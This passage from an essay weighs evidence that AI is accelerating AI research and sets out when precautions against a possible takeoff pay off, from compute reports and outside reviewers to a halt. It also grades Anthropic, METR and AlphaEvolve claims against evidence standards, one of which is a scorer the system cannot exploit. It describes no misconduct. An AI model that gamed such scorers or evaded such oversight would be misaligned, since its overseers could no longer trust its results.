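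This calculation assumes the precautions work. If they had only a 50 percent chance of preventing the loss, the threshold would rise to about 17 percent.

It also helps to say in advance what evidence would change one's mind. Writing for Redwood Research in April 2026, Greenblatt said that his median estimate of the time until AI could automate coding would fall from four years to perhaps 1.3 if he came to believe that Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive. Publishing such a statement makes it harder to explain the evidence away later.

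One objection is that comparing harms in this way can justify almost anything. If a missed takeoff could kill everyone, an advocate can claim that missing one is a million times worse than taking unnecessary precautions. Precautions are then worth taking at a probability of one in a million, so any rumour would be enough to justify them.

Part of the answer is that the ratio belongs to a particular precaution, and precautions differ enormously in cost. These figures are invented:

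| Precaution | Cost of a missed takeoff, as a multiple of the precaution's cost | Worth taking above, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on how a company uses its compute | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Outside reviewers inside the company | 100 | 1 |
| A delay of some months before the next model | 10 | 9 |
| A halt of several years | 2 | 33 |

At 3 percent, only the reports and the reviewers are worthwhile. At 20 percent, the delay is also worthwhile, and at 43 percent, the halt is too. Anyone who favors the halt has to justify the figure of 2, including the harm a false alarm would do by delaying medicines and reducing trust.

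That won't satisfy an advocate who thinks the loss is practically infinite, since the ratio is then enormous even for a halt of several years. But at a probability of one in a million, the same reasoning also counts against the halt. A halt also has some tiny chance of causing a disaster, for instance by handing the lead to a more reckless developer, and nobody can say which chance is bigger. The method is useful only where evidence can change the probabilities, as it can between 3 and 43 percent.

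People who disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is can still agree on the easier precautions. Toner and colleagues report that the experts at the Georgetown workshop, despite their differences, broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and called for preparation now.

### Three present claims

Three current claims illustrate the standards: AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving in Gemini's training time, the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed.

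| Standard | 1 percent saving | Eightfold code | Twofold acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, equally tuned baseline | Unknown | Fails | Unknown |
| Full budget | Unknown | Fails | Unknown |
| Number of attempts | Unknown | Not needed | Meets |
| Novelty search | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Scorer the system can't exploit | Meets | Fails | Unknown |
| Open code and logs | Fails | Fails | Fails |
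| Scale of use | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Attribution | Meets | Meets for code, unknown for research | Unknown |
| Baseline period and threshold fixed in advance | Not needed | Fails | Meets for the threshold, fails for the period |

There is good reason to trust the scorer behind AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving, because a fake speedup would have shown up in Google's own computing bill. The old and new rules did the same job, so the saving clearly came from the change of rules. But AlphaEvolve's advantage over other methods is unproven without the number of attempts or a comparison on an equal budget.

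The eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer is also real. According to Anthropic, the number stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, so it hardly matters which of those years is the baseline. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. AI is the likely cause, because Claude wrote most of the code and the timing fits. But lines of code are a very poor measure of research, and the count leaves out what the AI cost and how long people spent reviewing its work.

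METR's twofold estimate is harder to judge. It does well on disclosing attempts, because METR published the full range of results from its alternative analyses, not just the most striking one. Anthropic's policy included the threshold of two by July 2026, months before METR reported. The August risk report, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, makes the comparison with "pre-AI-acceleration rates", which leaves the choice of baseline months open to dispute. The scorer and the attribution remain unknown because the benchmarks are nearly exhausted and evidence has been redacted.

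Successive estimates of the speedup have at least all risen. Mowshowitz notes that an Anthropic system card from six weeks earlier put it at 1.5 or more, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The result therefore surprised at least one well-informed forecaster, which makes it less likely that people simply found what they were looking for. But the later estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 both rely on Anthropic's index, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

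The twofold acceleration is unproven by the standard for a scientific finding, but the evidence is more than enough for a warning that justifies the less burdensome precautions, such as regular compute reports and outside reviewers with real access. The case for a long halt is much less clear, because it depends on how likely this acceleration is to turn into a takeoff, and we can't infer that from a doubling of speed alone.
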